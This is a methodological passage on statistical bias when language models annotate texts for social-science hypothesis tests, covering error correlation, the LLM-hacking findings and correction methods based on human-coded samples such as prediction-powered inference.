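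Errors that differ with the outcome are more dangerous, because they can create an association where none exists. Suppose 20% of each party's speeches criticize wasteful spending, and the annotator catches 90% of these in both parties. It also wrongly marks 5% of the other Republican speeches and 10% of the other Democratic ones, perhaps because the Democrats sound more critical in general. The annotator is right 92% of the time overall, but it marks 22% of Republican speeches and 26% of Democratic ones. With 12,000 speeches split evenly between the parties, that difference has a p-value below one in a million.

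Neither the Bonferroni correction nor fresh texts would protect against this, since the annotator makes the same mistakes on every sample. Even errors that average to zero can bias a comparison between groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a language model scores one group too high by $\delta/2$ and an equally large group too low by $\delta/2$, so the difference between the groups is wrong by $\delta$.

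Annotation errors are most likely to correlate with the outcome when the text reveals it. A furious restaurant review reveals its star rating, and the annotator may be more inclined to find rude staff in it than in a mild review. Many speeches reveal the speaker's party. A headline doesn't reveal how many people clicked on it, so errors there could correlate with clicks only through some other property. For example, if the annotator tends to mark dramatic headlines as surprising, surprise may appear to predict clicks because drama does.

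In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often annotation errors lead to wrong conclusions. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses, treating the results from human annotations as correct. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models about half the time. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The error rate varied widely by task, from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models classifying ideology.

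Those rates probably overstate the risk for the hypotheses of Movva and colleagues. Errors were most common for p-values near 0.05, where they approached 70%, and a threshold of 0.0025 excludes those cases. Newer models should also annotate more accurately, although accuracy explained only 8% of the variation in risk. More troublingly, Baumann and colleagues could get a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect by picking among the models and a few paraphrased prompts. Researchers should therefore settle on the annotator and its prompt before they see any held-out results.

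### Correcting with human judgements

The published pipeline does not correct for annotation errors, but statisticians have developed several methods that would fit. They all need people to annotate a random sample of the held-out texts. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine such a sample with a much larger set of machine predictions and still get valid confidence intervals, however bad the predictions are.

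In HypotheSAEs, the annotation is a predictor in the regression, which some versions of the method handle badly. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, deal with this case by running the same regression three times:

$$\hat{\beta} = \hat{\beta}_{\text{model, large}} + \big(\hat{\beta}_{\text{human, small}} - \hat{\beta}_{\text{model, small}}\big).$$

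The first coefficient uses the model's annotations of the texts that nobody has checked. The other two use the human-coded sample, one with the human answers and one with the model's. The difference between these two estimates the bias from the model's annotations. In the example about wasteful spending, the model's separation on the unchecked texts is about 0.055. If the separation on the human-coded sample is 0.06 with the model's answers and 0.01 with the human answers, the corrected estimate is 0.055 + 0.01 − 0.06 = 0.005.

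To get a confidence interval, Kluger and colleagues resample the texts with replacement and repeat the whole calculation many times. With 20 hypotheses, using the middle 99.75% of the results as the interval would match the Bonferroni threshold. A poor annotator widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. An extra factor controls how much weight the model's annotations get, so that in large samples the interval is no wider than one from the human answers alone.

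Design-based supervised learning is a related method that uses the known probability that each text was chosen for human coding. If people code one text in ten, each disagreement between them and the model counts ten times, to stand in for the texts they didn't read. The probabilities needn't be equal, so researchers can have people read more of the texts the model marked. This helps greatly with rare properties such as food poisoning, because a plain random sample would contain few examples of them.

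Correction reduces statistical power. Suppose a hypothesis fits a fifth of speeches, people code 500 speeches, and their answers correlate at 0.75 with the model's. The correction then adds a standard error of about 0.04, so a true separation of 0.12 would pass the 0.0025 threshold only about half the time. Coding 500 texts for each of 20 hypotheses also takes 10,000 judgements, or about 56 hours at 20 seconds each. On real tasks, Baumann and colleagues found that corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

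Researchers can recover some of the lost statistical power by keeping the model's probability that a text matches instead of its yes-or-no answer, according to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026). They could also reserve human coding for the few hypotheses they plan to follow up.

Correcting for annotation errors does not fix a vague description of a concept. In simulations with design-based supervised learning, *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) found that an incomplete definition left estimates biased even when the language model made almost no errors. HypotheSAEs defines each concept by a single phrase, such as "mentions or proposes reforms". One coder might count a call to repeal a law as a reform and another might not. Researchers have to settle such cases in writing before the human coding starts, or the correction will move the estimate towards the wrong concept.
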